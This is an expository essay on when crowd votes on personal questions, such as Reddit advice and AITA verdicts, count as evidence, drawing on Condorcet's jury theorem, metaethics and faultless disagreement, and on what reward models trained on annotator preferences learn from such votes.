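# When Crowd Votes on Personal Questions Are Evidence, and What Reward Models Learn from Them

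## Crowd votes, jury theorems and reward models

A crowd vote on a personal question is the combined judgment of many people on a matter in one person's life, such as whether they behaved badly in a quarrel or should leave their job. Suppose a woman (the asker) describes her job on an internet forum and asks whether she should leave it. Of the 101 members who vote, 61 choose "leave" and 40 choose "stay". The asker has to decide how much weight to give the result. Someone training an AI model may also have to decide how to treat these votes, since developers use people's verdicts and preferences to teach models which replies are better.

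The classic argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result in probability. Under its premises, the majority vote of a large crowd of mediocre judges is almost never wrong. Those premises are demanding, and votes on personal questions take several forms, some of which fit the premises less well than others.

### Where the votes come from

Much of the research draws on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) puts its audience at 2.8 million visitors a week. Its founder, Marc Beaulac, recalls in WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA* that when the forum began, he wanted someone outside his social circle to tell him whether he was in the right, and that one person replied.

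An asker on the forum describes a conflict, and readers comment with a label. The labels include YTA ("you're the asshole"), NTA ("not the asshole"), ESH ("everyone sucks here") and NAH ("no assholes here"). Readers also vote comments up or down, and after 18 hours a bot attaches a verdict to the post.

Accounts conflict on how the bot reaches that verdict. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) and WHYY both report that it takes the label of the top-scoring comment. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) reports that it adds up the upvotes of all comments carrying each label. The two rules can produce opposite verdicts. If one NTA comment has 900 upvotes and three YTA comments have 400 each, the verdict is NTA under the first rule and YTA under the second.

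How much an asker can learn from a verdict also depends on how common that verdict is, how early the top comment appears and how many commenters vote. *amitheasshole flairs*, a page of statistics from the forum's bot for November 2022 to April 2023, lists 72 percent of verdicts as NTA and only 16 percent as YTA. An asker can therefore expect acquittal before anyone has read her post, so she should learn more from a YTA than from an NTA. The same page reports that the top comment appears after 14.5 minutes on average, so the winning text is usually visible for nearly all of the 18 hours. Not everyone who comments votes, and Goglia and colleagues found no label in about half of the comments.

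These labels assign blame for a conflict, so they would be of little use to the woman with the job, who wants to know what to do. Reddit has other forums for that, and *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* describes them as a major part of the platform. Upvotes there usually go to free-text replies. Suppose 70 readers upvote "Leave, but find another job first". Some may favor leaving, others may favor caution, and a few may just have liked the wording, but the count doesn't separate these reasons.

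A third source is paid annotators. AI companies hire them to read a question with two or more replies from a model and mark the best one by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Annotators do not choose the questions, and they follow the company's instructions, whose wording matters a good deal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes between asking annotators whether a reply is true, whether most people would find it offensive, and which reply best fits company policy. A comparison of two replies about the woman's job could record any of these judgments.

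### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published his theorem about majority votes between two alternatives in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its modern form. The theorem assumes that one alternative is right regardless of how people vote, and whatever makes it right is called the target of the vote. Each voter must have the same probability *p* of choosing the right alternative, called the voter's competence, and *p* must be greater than one half. The voters must also be independent, so that learning that one of them is right doesn't change the probability that another is.

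It follows that as an odd-sized group grows, the probability that its majority is right increases and tends to 1.

The reason is that each vote is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on the truth with probability *p*. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles near *p* over many tosses, and since *p* is above one half, the correct votes end up in the majority. Proving that reliability rises at every step takes a harder combinatorial argument. Three voters with a competence of 0.6 already show the effect. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. Their majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a little better than any one of them alone.

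For any odd number *N* of voters, the same reasoning adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half are right:

$$P_{\text{correct}}(N,p)=\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{N-k}$$

Here *k* is the number of correct votes, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways of picking which *k* voters are the correct ones. The sum gives these values:

| Competence of each voter | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
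|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.84 | above 0.999 |
| 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

So if the 101 forum members each have a 0.6 chance of being right about the woman's job, their majority has a 0.98 chance. If each has a 0.55 chance, the majority still has a 0.84 chance. Real threads are often larger. Chen and colleagues gathered 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, about 400 per dilemma, and merged the four labels into two, asker at fault or not. With 401 voters who each have a 0.55 chance of being right, the majority has a 0.98 chance, so most such verdicts would be nearly certain if the premises held.

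The bottom row of the table shows that at a competence of 0.4, the majority of 101 voters is right only 2 times in 100, and adding voters makes the result worse. This can happen even when every voter is sincere. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes by jury on the Solana blockchain, distinguishes honesty, which is voting for what one believes, from competence, which is believing what is true. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that systematic incompetence is unstable, because a voter who becomes aware of it can reverse all her judgments and so become competent. That is plausible for a weather forecaster, who finds out whether each forecast was right. But a forum member who told a stranger to quit her job will seldom hear how it went, and without that knowledge she can't tell that her judgments need reversing.

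The premise of equal competence also matters more than it may seem to. Adding voters helps when they are about as good as the existing ones, but it can hurt when they are much worse. Suppose the woman has a close friend who is right about her life with probability 0.9, and she adds two strangers who are each right with probability 0.6. The majority of the three is right with probability 0.79, so she would have done better to ask the friend alone.

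List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, extended the theorem to votes among several options in which the most popular one wins. Each voter must be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. With four labels, as on r/AmItheAsshole, 101 independent voters who choose the right label with probability 0.4 and each wrong one with probability 0.2 will put the right label first about 98 times in 100. If there were only two options, the majority of 101 independent voters who were each right with probability 0.4 would usually be wrong.

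All these figures describe a vote before anyone has counted it. The woman knows the count, and that changes the calculation. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, returned to a formula of Condorcet's by which the reliability of a known result depends on the voters' competence and on the margin in votes. The size of the group and the winning percentage drop out. If neither answer was likelier at the outset, and the majority leads by *d* votes, then

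$$P(\text{majority right}\mid d)=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) works through a case with 14 advisers, each right with probability 0.7. Before the votes are counted, the probability that the majority is right is 0.938. If the count turns out to be 8 to 6, it drops to 0.845. The difference can be much larger for the woman. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, a result of 61 to 40 makes the majority right with probability 0.9998. A result of 51 to 50 would lower that to 0.6, the same as for a single voter, because the other hundred votes cancel out.

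All of these numbers depend on *p*, which the woman doesn't know. Goodin and Estlund tried to infer it from the result by running the theorem backwards. In a large vote, the share of correct votes should be close to the voters' average competence, so a split of 60 to 40 fits an average of 0.6 if the majority is right, or 0.4 if it is wrong. They rightly regard narrowing *p* to two values as a considerable aid, but the two values give the woman opposite advice. To choose between them, she needs to know something about the voters beyond the tally.

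### From preferences to a reward model

AI developers use votes as training data. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train one model on people's preferences and then use that model to train another. Coyne divides the simplest version into four steps.

1. People rank replies. An annotator might read the woman's question with two replies, one that advises her to leave (A) and one that advises her to stay (B), and prefer A.
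2. If several people have ranked the same replies, the developer combines their rankings. The developer can keep only the majority's choice or keep the percentage on each side.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the results. This is a model that takes a question and a reply and returns a number, higher for replies that people would be expected to prefer.
4. The developer uses those numbers to train the model that will talk to users. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

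Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the final model directly on the preferences. Coyne says that almost all of the analysis applies to them too.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of the two replies, the probability that a person prefers A is

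$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The log-odds that A wins equal the difference of the scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 means that A wins about 73 percent of the time. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the sum of −log *P*(chosen ≻ rejected) over all comparisons. A neural network computes the scores from the text, so the reward model can also score replies that nobody has voted on. This makes the model useful, but it also means that a mistake in the votes can spread to questions the voters never saw.

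If the 101 members had compared replies A and B and split 61 to 40 as before, the best-fitting difference in Bradley–Terry scores would be ln(61/40), or about 0.42. If the crowd were ten times larger and split 610 to 400, the best-fitting difference would still be 0.42. The larger crowd would matter a great deal in Condorcet's calculation, because the margin would grow from 21 votes to 210. Condorcet's formula gives the probability that the majority is right, if the voters are competent and independent, whereas a Bradley–Terry score reflects how popular a reply is with the people who compared it.

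According to Coyne, reasoning like Condorcet's may justify keeping only the majority's answer when annotators give evidence about an objective fact. But Coyne treats the percentages as the finding when the fact in question is what a community believes, so a developer who keeps only the majority's answer loses that information.

### The question for personal votes

It is unclear which description fits the woman's case. There may be nothing that makes "leave" right or wrong for her. If there is, it may be a fact about her life in five years, which strangers are badly placed to know. All 101 of them read only her account of the job, so an omission in it could mislead them all. Dietrich and Spiekermann think that larger groups tend to be more reliable, on premises weaker than Condorcet's, but that the prediction that crowds will be nearly infallible is wrong in almost all real applications.

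If the members' competence is 0.6, the majority that said "leave" is almost certainly right, and if it is 0.4, that majority is almost certainly wrong, but the reward model learns to score the advice 0.42 higher in both cases. Anyone who wants to act on such a vote or train a model on it therefore has to find out which of Condorcet's premises hold for personal questions, and what a model has learned from the votes when those premises fail.

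## Deciding what would make the answer right

Condorcet's theorem assumes that there is an objectively right answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems. This is easy to accept in a criminal trial, since the defendant either committed the crime or didn't. When a woman asks a forum whether to leave her job, it is much less obvious what would make a vote correct.

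Whether a question has a correct answer depends partly on its wording. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss the 2016 referendum on Britain's EU membership. Asking voters what they "prefer" would have collected preferences, while asking whether membership was "better for the UK" would have called for a judgment that could be false. Voters were actually asked what the UK "should" do, and whether that has a correct answer depends on how one reads the word and on one's metaethics, or view of what moral and evaluative claims are about. "Should she leave her job?" is ambiguous in the same way.

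Philosophers have proposed several things that could make an answer to a personal question right. The proposals differ on whether a majority can be mistaken and whether asking more people helps.

### Facts about the asker

On the simplest account, "leave" is right if leaving would make the woman's life go better than staying. Even a unanimous crowd can be wrong about this, though more voters help if they meet Condorcet's usual conditions of competence and independence. She will live only one of the two lives being compared, so even she can't fully check the answer afterwards. The comparison also needs a measure of how well a life goes. If leaving would bring her less money and more free time, knowing both doesn't settle which life is better.

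Another possible standard is what the asker would want if she knew the relevant facts. Someone who wants to quit because she thinks her firm is about to close may want to stay once she learns that it isn't. What she would want is a fact about her psychology, so both she and the majority can be mistaken about it. But strangers often vote for what they would want in her place, and those votes are evidence about her case only to the extent that their wants resemble hers. A thousand more such votes would give a more precise estimate of what the voters want, which may still differ from what she would want.

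Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a related idea for elections. Each voter has a true preference, which she may misjudge, and under plausible conditions a large vote is likely to find the option that most voters truly prefer. That may be enough in an election, because the result applies to the people who voted, but on the forum 101 people vote and the result applies to somebody else.

### Moral facts and suitable judges

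The "should" in the woman's question may also be moral, for instance if quitting would leave a sick colleague with her work. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, a majority can be mistaken, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. We can't easily check whether voters meet that condition, because no later event will show that quitting in the middle of a project was wrong.

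Other philosophers tie the right answer to the reactions of suitable judges. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume's standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, delicate feeling, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He grants that many people think all feelings about beauty are right, since a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, but he observes that nobody sticks to this when two works differ widely in quality. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would sound as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife.

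He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When the cask is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The people who laughed would have voted that the wine had no such taste, and a larger crowd of similar people would have reached the same wrong answer by more votes.

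Hume thinks that most people lack at least one of the qualities of a true judge, so a majority can easily be mistaken, and adding voters helps only if they have those qualities. He treats the identity of the true judges as a question of fact that people can argue about with evidence. But his standard cannot settle a disagreement between two people who differ only in temperament, age or country, when neither is at fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Preferring a safe job to an exciting one seems to be a difference of this kind, so even a panel of Hume's judges could split over the woman's job without any of them being wrong.

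In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth defined moral rightness by the reactions of an imaginary observer rather than real judges, in what Kawall calls perhaps the best-known explicit defence of ideal observer theory. A summary from the Swiss university EPFL lists the observer's traits: knowledge of all nonmoral facts, the power to imagine every experience vividly, disinterest, dispassion, consistency, and normality in all other respects. Moral facts are excluded because including them would make the definition circular. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that people have something to disagree about because the same observer is the standard for everyone. A forum majority can fall short of this standard. Extra voters may help a little, because one reader's anger can offset another's indulgence, but they can't supply facts that the post leaves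 out.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, the philosopher David Lewis (1999) offered a more down-to-earth version, in which something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. Value therefore depends on our attitudes, but Lewis denies that our opinions about it are automatically true. The majority can be mistaken, because what 61 people favor after skimming a post may not be what they would favor under better conditions.

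Lewis says that the definition has to specify who "we" are, which matters a lot for a vote. If "we" means people in general, the voters at least belong to the right population. If it means the asker alone, the theory is close to the view that the right answer is what she would want if informed. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, discusses the problem of non-convergence, which is that "we" may not all respond alike. In that case, there is no single answer for a larger crowd to converge on.

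### The community's standard

For some questions, such as whether a remark is rude in a particular office, the right answer may be whatever the community thinks. Many posts on r/AmItheAsshole can also be read as asking whether ordinary people would object to what the asker did. Coyne distinguishes two ways voters can give evidence of a community's views. The voters may be good at judging what the community thinks, or they may just belong to a representative sample of it.

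On this view, the community can't be wrong about its own standard, but the majority of a sample can differ from the majority of the community. Members of the sample don't need any insight, since each only has to report her own opinion. Condorcet's arithmetic still applies, but it now gives the chance that the sample's majority matches the community's. If 55 percent of the community thinks the woman should leave, a randomly chosen member has a 0.55 chance of agreeing with the community's majority, and the majority of 101 such members has a 0.84 chance.

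Having more voters reduces the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from forum members choosing which posts to answer. With 61 votes out of 101, the standard error of the percentage is about 5 points. With ten times as many voters and the same split, it is about 1.5 points.

### If there is no fact to find

Expressivists hold that value judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith sets out a puzzle that helps explain the appeal of this view. Moral judgments seem to express beliefs, they seem to have a necessary connection with motivation, and motivation seems to require desire. These three claims look inconsistent, and expressivists resolve the puzzle by rejecting the first.

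In A. J. Ayer's early version of expressivism, voting "leave" is something like cheering the woman on. The majority can't be mistaken, because there is no fact to be mistaken about, and a larger vote only shows how common the attitude is. Simon Blackburn's more sophisticated version allows attitudes to stand in logical relations, so "she should leave" and "she should not leave" do conflict. A voter can then call the majority wrong, but doing so means taking a side. Condorcet's calculation needs a separate fact that each vote has some probability of matching, and taking a side doesn't identify one.

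### Disagreement without a mistake

If "leave" is the right answer, 40 of the 101 members got it wrong. Many people would hesitate to say that about advice on someone's life, since both sides may have judged well. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel defines the title term as a case where one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. His main examples are matters of taste, such as whether Matisse was a better painter than Picasso.

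Kölbel then gives a short argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. Suppose Ann believes the woman should leave and Bill believes she should not. If she should leave, Bill's belief is untrue, and if she should not, Ann's is. So one of them believes something untrue, and believing something untrue is a mistake. Anyone who thinks Ann and Bill could both be faultless has to reject a step in this argument.

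Realists accept the argument and look for a weaker sense of "faultless", in which Bill may have a false belief and still have reasoned as he should. Hu (2020) defends a view of this sort in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*. Schafer (2011) argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that faultless disagreement about taste is compatible with realism, and *Faultless Moral Disagreement* makes a similar case for morality.

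Two careful readers can disagree about whether the woman's manager will improve, and one of them will be wrong through no fault of her own. This kind of disagreement does not undermine the jury theorem, because there is still a fact that the majority can get right or wrong. Kölbel finds it puzzling that a fully informed and flawless thinker could end up believing something false, and thinks that such a person should have been more cautious. That worry is reasonable for paintings, but it has less force on a forum, where nobody is fully informed and the format invites people to pick a side on a hunch.

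Another view is that Ann and Bill don't disagree, because each is only reporting a personal preference. The 61 votes for "leave" and the 40 for "stay" could then all be true, and there would be no single question for the majority to be right or wrong about. Kölbel objects that this confuses two beliefs. Suppose that on Monday he believes both that Matisse is better and that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, he has changed his mind. He wants to say that his Monday belief about Matisse was false but his Monday belief about his preference was true, which he couldn't say if they were the same belief. He has the same objection to reading "better" as "better by my group's standard". A forum member can sensibly say that her community admires overwork and is wrong to do so.

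Kölbel's own answer is relativism about truth. The same claim can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's, and a person makes a mistake by believing something that is untrue from their own perspective. Ann and Bill can then disagree without either being at fault. He doesn't think every disagreement is like this. If one person correctly believes that there are 25 chairs in a room, nobody can correctly deny it.

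In *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, MacFarlane (2005) explains relativism in terms of assessment-sensitive claims, whose truth can vary with the context from which someone assesses them. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) recalls saying at age ten that fish sticks are delicious. He now denies this, and judged by his present taste, his earlier claim was wrong.

If advice works like this, a vote can be right by one standard and wrong by another. Suppose each of 101 independent votes has a 0.56 chance of being right by one standard, and therefore a 0.44 chance by the opposite one. The majority will be right about 89% of the time by the first standard and 11% by the second. Condorcet's question therefore can't be answered until somebody picks a standard. For a decision about the woman's life, the obvious choice is her own, although in five years she may judge the decision by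 tastes she acquired in the new job.

In *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision*, Carter works out what relativism means for someone who faces disagreement. Normally, disagreement from someone as able and well informed as you is a reason to doubt yourself, because beforehand you would have thought the two of you equally likely to be right. Under relativism this doesn't follow, since people with equal ability and evidence may still have different standards. Carter argues that the same applies to people who know more than you do. He concludes that under relativism these disagreements never make it rational to revise a belief, and he counts this against relativism. For the woman, it would mean that she need not change her view at all when 61 clever and well-informed strangers disagree with her.

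Even if relativism is true, however, votes can be evidence for an asker when the voters share her standard and she may have misapplied it. In Carter's example, Libby and her colleague Eunice disagree about whether the comedian Bob Saget is funny. Eunice usually shares Libby's sense of humor, so the disagreement gives Libby some reason to wonder whether she was tired or distracted when she watched him.

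MacFarlane also asks why people argue about taste if there is no neutral truth about it. He suggests that controversy is uncomfortable and so pushes people toward shared standards. Some forum votes may work this way. A member who writes that nobody should put up with unpaid overtime may be trying to change what the asker and other readers will tolerate. If so, her vote is poor evidence of what they tolerated before.

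### Splitting the question

No single view has to cover everything in the woman's question. An expressivist about values can still think the crowd is wrong about overtime law. "Should she leave her job?" contains at least four kinds of question, and a vote could track different things in each.

| Part | Example | What would make an answer right | What a vote could track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Does her employer owe her overtime pay? | The law, her contract and her hours | The answer, if voters know the law and she has described her job correctly |
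| Predictive | Would she find a similar job within six months? | What would happen if she left | The answer, if voters know the job market in her field |
| Evaluative | Is more time at home worth a 15 percent pay cut? | Most plausibly, what she would want if informed | The voters' preferences, and hers only indirectly |
| Moral | May she leave while a colleague is on sick leave? | A moral fact, the response of ideal judges or a community's standard | A community's standard, if the voters represent it; a moral fact, if they are competent judges of it |

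The tally mixes all of these together, which can make the result look much stronger than it is. At a competence of 0.6, a 61 to 40 majority has a 0.9998 probability of being right only if all 101 voters are answering the same question. Suppose only 35 of them were predicting whether she would find another job, and they split 20 to 15, while the rest were voting about money or loyalty. The margin on the prediction is then 5 votes, and Condorcet's formula gives 0.88. The tally doesn't show which question each voter had in mind, so nobody can work out that margin from it.

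A vote on the whole question can contradict the majority view on each of its parts. Suppose all 101 voters agree that she should leave only if she would find another job and the extra time would be worth the pay cut. 34 think both are true, 34 think only that she would find a job, and 33 think only that the time would be worth it. A majority of 68 thinks she would find a job and a majority of 67 thinks the time would be worth it, but only 34 vote "leave". If both majorities are right, the forum has given her the wrong advice.

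How the options are defined can also cause trouble. "Leave" covers both quitting tomorrow and quitting once she has found something else. The philosopher David Estlund pointed out that redrawing the options in a vote can change how likely people are to choose correctly. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that this happens because a very specific option often seems unlikely even when it is correct, just as it seems unlikely that you ate exactly 139 corn flakes this morning. If the woman asked people to choose between "leave on March 1 with two months' savings" and "anything else", few would pick the first option even if it were best. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this is a problem only where the options differ greatly in how specific they are. An asker can mostly avoid it by describing each option in similar detail.

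### Three roles for annotators

A developer who trains a model on votes also has to decide what the votes are for. Coyne describes three roles for annotators. In *extension*, they stand in for the designers and judge cases the designers have no time for, so the designers can overrule them at will. In *evidence*, their judgments are reasons to believe something about a matter of fact or what a community thinks. In *authority*, their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees, much as a small legislature's decision would. Coyne thinks annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developer probably has to consent to it.

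Each role calls for different procedures. The questions in the table below adapt Coyne's sample instructions to the woman's job.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to count them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' answers | A majority label is usually enough |
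| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, which reply would leave her better off? | See whether annotators agree with one another | A majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Which reply would most people here give? | Not by agreement, since disagreement is part of the finding | Keep the percentages |
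| Authority | A random, representative sample | Which reply should the model be able to give? | Not by agreement, since annotators are setting the standard | Whatever is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

Coyne finds all three in published work. InstructGPT, from 2022, is an example of extension. The OpenAI researchers who built it wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. In the same year, Anthropic researchers treated crowdworkers as a source of evidence, letting them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne classes jury learning, another 2022 project, under authority because the developer openly decides whose views should determine a model's output, and in what proportion.

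Coyne also argues that some mixtures of these roles are incoherent. Extension and authority are "flatly inconsistent", because a developer who selects annotators for agreement, or overrules them, removes the independence that the annotators' authority requires. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since annotators can't follow both the designers' opinion and some other standard when the two differ. Coyne allows an exception where the designers only want to track the facts or the community's views. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in Estlund's example of a jury. People have reason to accept its verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors are randomly selected.

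Suppose the 101 forum members are a representative sample and a developer wants to learn the community's view. The designers, who favor leaving, drop half of the 40 "stay" votes, so the split becomes 61 to 20. Support for leaving rises from 60 to 75 percent, and the best-fitting difference in Bradley–Terry scores rises from 0.42 to 1.12. Coyne is right in this case, because the developer no longer has an accurate estimate of the community's view and has learned nothing new about the designers' view.

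Yet a similar filter could make sense for a factual question. If the designers have looked up the answers to twenty questions about employment law, an annotator's agreement with those answers measures what she knows. Testing against designers' answers helps to find good witnesses here, although Coyne treats it as a clear sign of extension. The conflict arises only where the designers have no better access to the truth than the annotators.

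Coyne is also too quick to rule out every mixture of extension and authority. A company may want its model to do whatever a representative panel decides, which resembles the exception that Coyne allows for evidence. The company could also set some limits and let the panel decide within them. Coyne makes a similar comparison to governments that set up independent agencies and then let them decide. But the company can't coherently give the panel a decision and then remove the members who decide it the wrong way.

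Coyne chooses a role for each question by asking what would make an answer right. If that is an objective fact or a community's view, the right role is evidence. If reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing settles the matter, Coyne rules out evidence and recommends extension or authority. A single reply can raise several such questions, so he advises developers to collect separate judgments on each.

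For the woman's job, questions about overtime law and her chances of finding work clearly call for evidence. Her choice between time and money fits none of the roles well, because the standard and the authority to decide are both hers, and she is neither a designer nor an annotator. A company or a representative panel can still properly decide how a model should handle such a choice, for instance whether it should recommend an option or only explain what she would give up with each.

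### Votes that define the answer

For some things, the vote itself makes the answer right. A candidate holds office because enough people voted for her. A post on r/AmItheAsshole carries a certain label because of how people voted, so they can't have been mistaken about which label it would carry. Someone might reply that the woman's question works the same way, so she should leave because 61 of 101 people said so, and the search for a target is unnecessary.

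But if the vote defines the right answer, the majority can't be wrong, so its verdict is no use as evidence. It is right with probability 1 whether three people voted or three thousand, and whether or not they read the post. The result shows how these people voted. If someone infers from it that the woman would be happier elsewhere, the right answer now depends on something other than the vote, and the majority may be wrong.

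The definition also has odd results. If a second forum votes "stay", both forums are right, and the woman still has to choose. The same votes could make an asker guilty or innocent, depending on which of the two reported counting rules the bot on r/AmItheAsshole uses. The definition leaves it unclear what the voters would be thinking about, because a member who weighs the woman's savings against her stress is trying to work out something that doesn't depend on how the count will go.

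A vote of this kind may still have authority. If two flatmates agree to let a forum decide who pays for a broken window, the loser has a reason to pay even if she thinks the verdict is mistaken. Most forum votes lack that basis. The voters are not a representative sample of any group, and the other person in the quarrel has rarely agreed to let them decide. The woman has no dispute to settle, and though she could promise herself to follow the result, she could release herself from that promise at any time.

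Giving people the authority to decide how a model behaves would not make their votes evidence about the question the model is asked. In one example, Coyne would let a representative group of people decide whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election. Their vote would determine what the model does, but it would have no bearing on who won. Similarly, if a representative panel decided that a model should encourage people to leave jobs like the woman's, the developer would have a reason to train the model that way, but the woman would have no new reason to think that leaving would be good for her.

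## Checking whether voters know what suits the asker

Suppose "leave" is the right answer if leaving would make the woman happier. Condorcet's theorem then requires each voter to be right about this more often than not. Whether a voter meets that condition depends on the asker as well as the voter. A forum member may know what suits people like herself and still give bad advice to a woman who wants different things from a job.

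### Voting from one's own case

Suppose 60 percent of people in jobs like the asker's would be happier leaving and 40 percent happier staying. Each voter has faced the choice, knows which group she belongs to, and votes for what suited her. The asker comes from the same population but doesn't yet know which group she belongs to.

If she would be happier leaving, each voter has a 0.6 chance of giving her the right answer, and the majority of 101 voters has a 0.98 chance. If she would be happier staying, those chances are 0.4 and 0.02. With ten thousand voters, the majority would be right for nearly every asker who would be happier leaving and wrong for nearly every asker who would be happier staying. Across all askers, a single voter is right 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Adding voters can raise this to at most 60 percent, the share of askers who would be happier leaving.

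With a result of 61 to 40, the woman should therefore look at the percentage rather than the margin, which is what would matter on Condorcet's premises. About 60 percent of people in her position would be happier leaving, so if she knows nothing else about herself, she has about a 0.6 chance of being one of them. Her chance would be the same if the result were 610 to 400.

Real voters also make mistakes about themselves. Let *q* be the probability that a voter is right about what would suit her, and *t* the probability that the same choice would suit the asker. A voter who answers from her own case gives the asker the right answer if the two are alike and she is right about herself, or if they differ and she is wrong about herself. If these mistakes are unrelated to whether the two are alike, her competence for this asker is

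$$p = tq+(1-t)(1-q)$$

If a voter is usually right about herself, this is above one half only when *t* is also above one half. If she is always right about herself but has an even chance of resembling the asker, her vote is no better than a coin flip.

The formula also shows how little the woman can infer from the tally. Many combinations of self-knowledge and shared interest produce the same 60 to 40 split:

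| Chance that a voter is right about herself | Share of people who would be happier leaving |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 62.5% |
| 0.80 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 75% |
| 0.60 | 100% |

The bottom row is Condorcet's case, in which leaving suits everybody and 40 percent of voters fail to see it. In the top row, nobody is mistaken, and people differ in what suits them. The woman's chance of being happier if she leaves is 0.6 in the top row and nearly 1 in the bottom row, and more votes wouldn't help her tell which case she is in.

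Voters can also try to set their own case aside and judge for the asker. *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads* offers some evidence that people can do this. In its two experiments, one with older couples and one with younger adults who didn't know each other well, both groups could, in principle, estimate another person's preferences independently of their own. Younger adults with more empathic concern did this better. Familiarity improved accuracy for lifestyle items but not for health items. A forum member, like every other voter, has only the asker's one-sided post to go on, so she probably falls back on her own preferences more often than someone who can ask questions.

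### Miller's theorem for voters with differing interests

In 1986, the political scientist Nicholas Miller extended Condorcet's theorem to voters whose interests conflict. He restates the result in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance* (1996), dividing voters into two groups by their "true" interests, meaning what they would prefer if fully informed. A voter is competent to the extent that she votes for the option that serves her own interest. The outcome is "correct" if it serves the larger group.

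If the two groups are equally competent, and more often right than wrong, the larger group will probably get its way, and the probability approaches 1 as the electorate grows. This also holds for groups of unequal competence, within a limit. The ratio of the larger group's size to the smaller group's must exceed the ratio of their competences, each measured from one half and with the smaller group's on top:

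$$\frac{M}{1-M}>\frac{p_{\text{minority}}-\tfrac12}{p_{\text{majority}}-\tfrac12}$$

Here *M* is the larger group's share of the voters. Suppose 60 percent would be happier leaving, which makes the left side 1.5. They recognize their interest with probability 0.6, while those who would be happier staying recognize theirs with probability 0.75, perhaps because many of them once left a similar job and regretted it. The right side is then 2.5, so the condition fails. Only 46 percent of votes go to "leave" (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), and a large forum will nearly always recommend staying, although most people would be happier leaving.

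The forum is advising only the asker, whereas an election can reasonably aim to serve the larger group. If she belongs to the smaller group, Miller's theorem implies that adding voters makes the vote more likely to give her the wrong answer. The better the voters know their own interests, the more reliably this happens.

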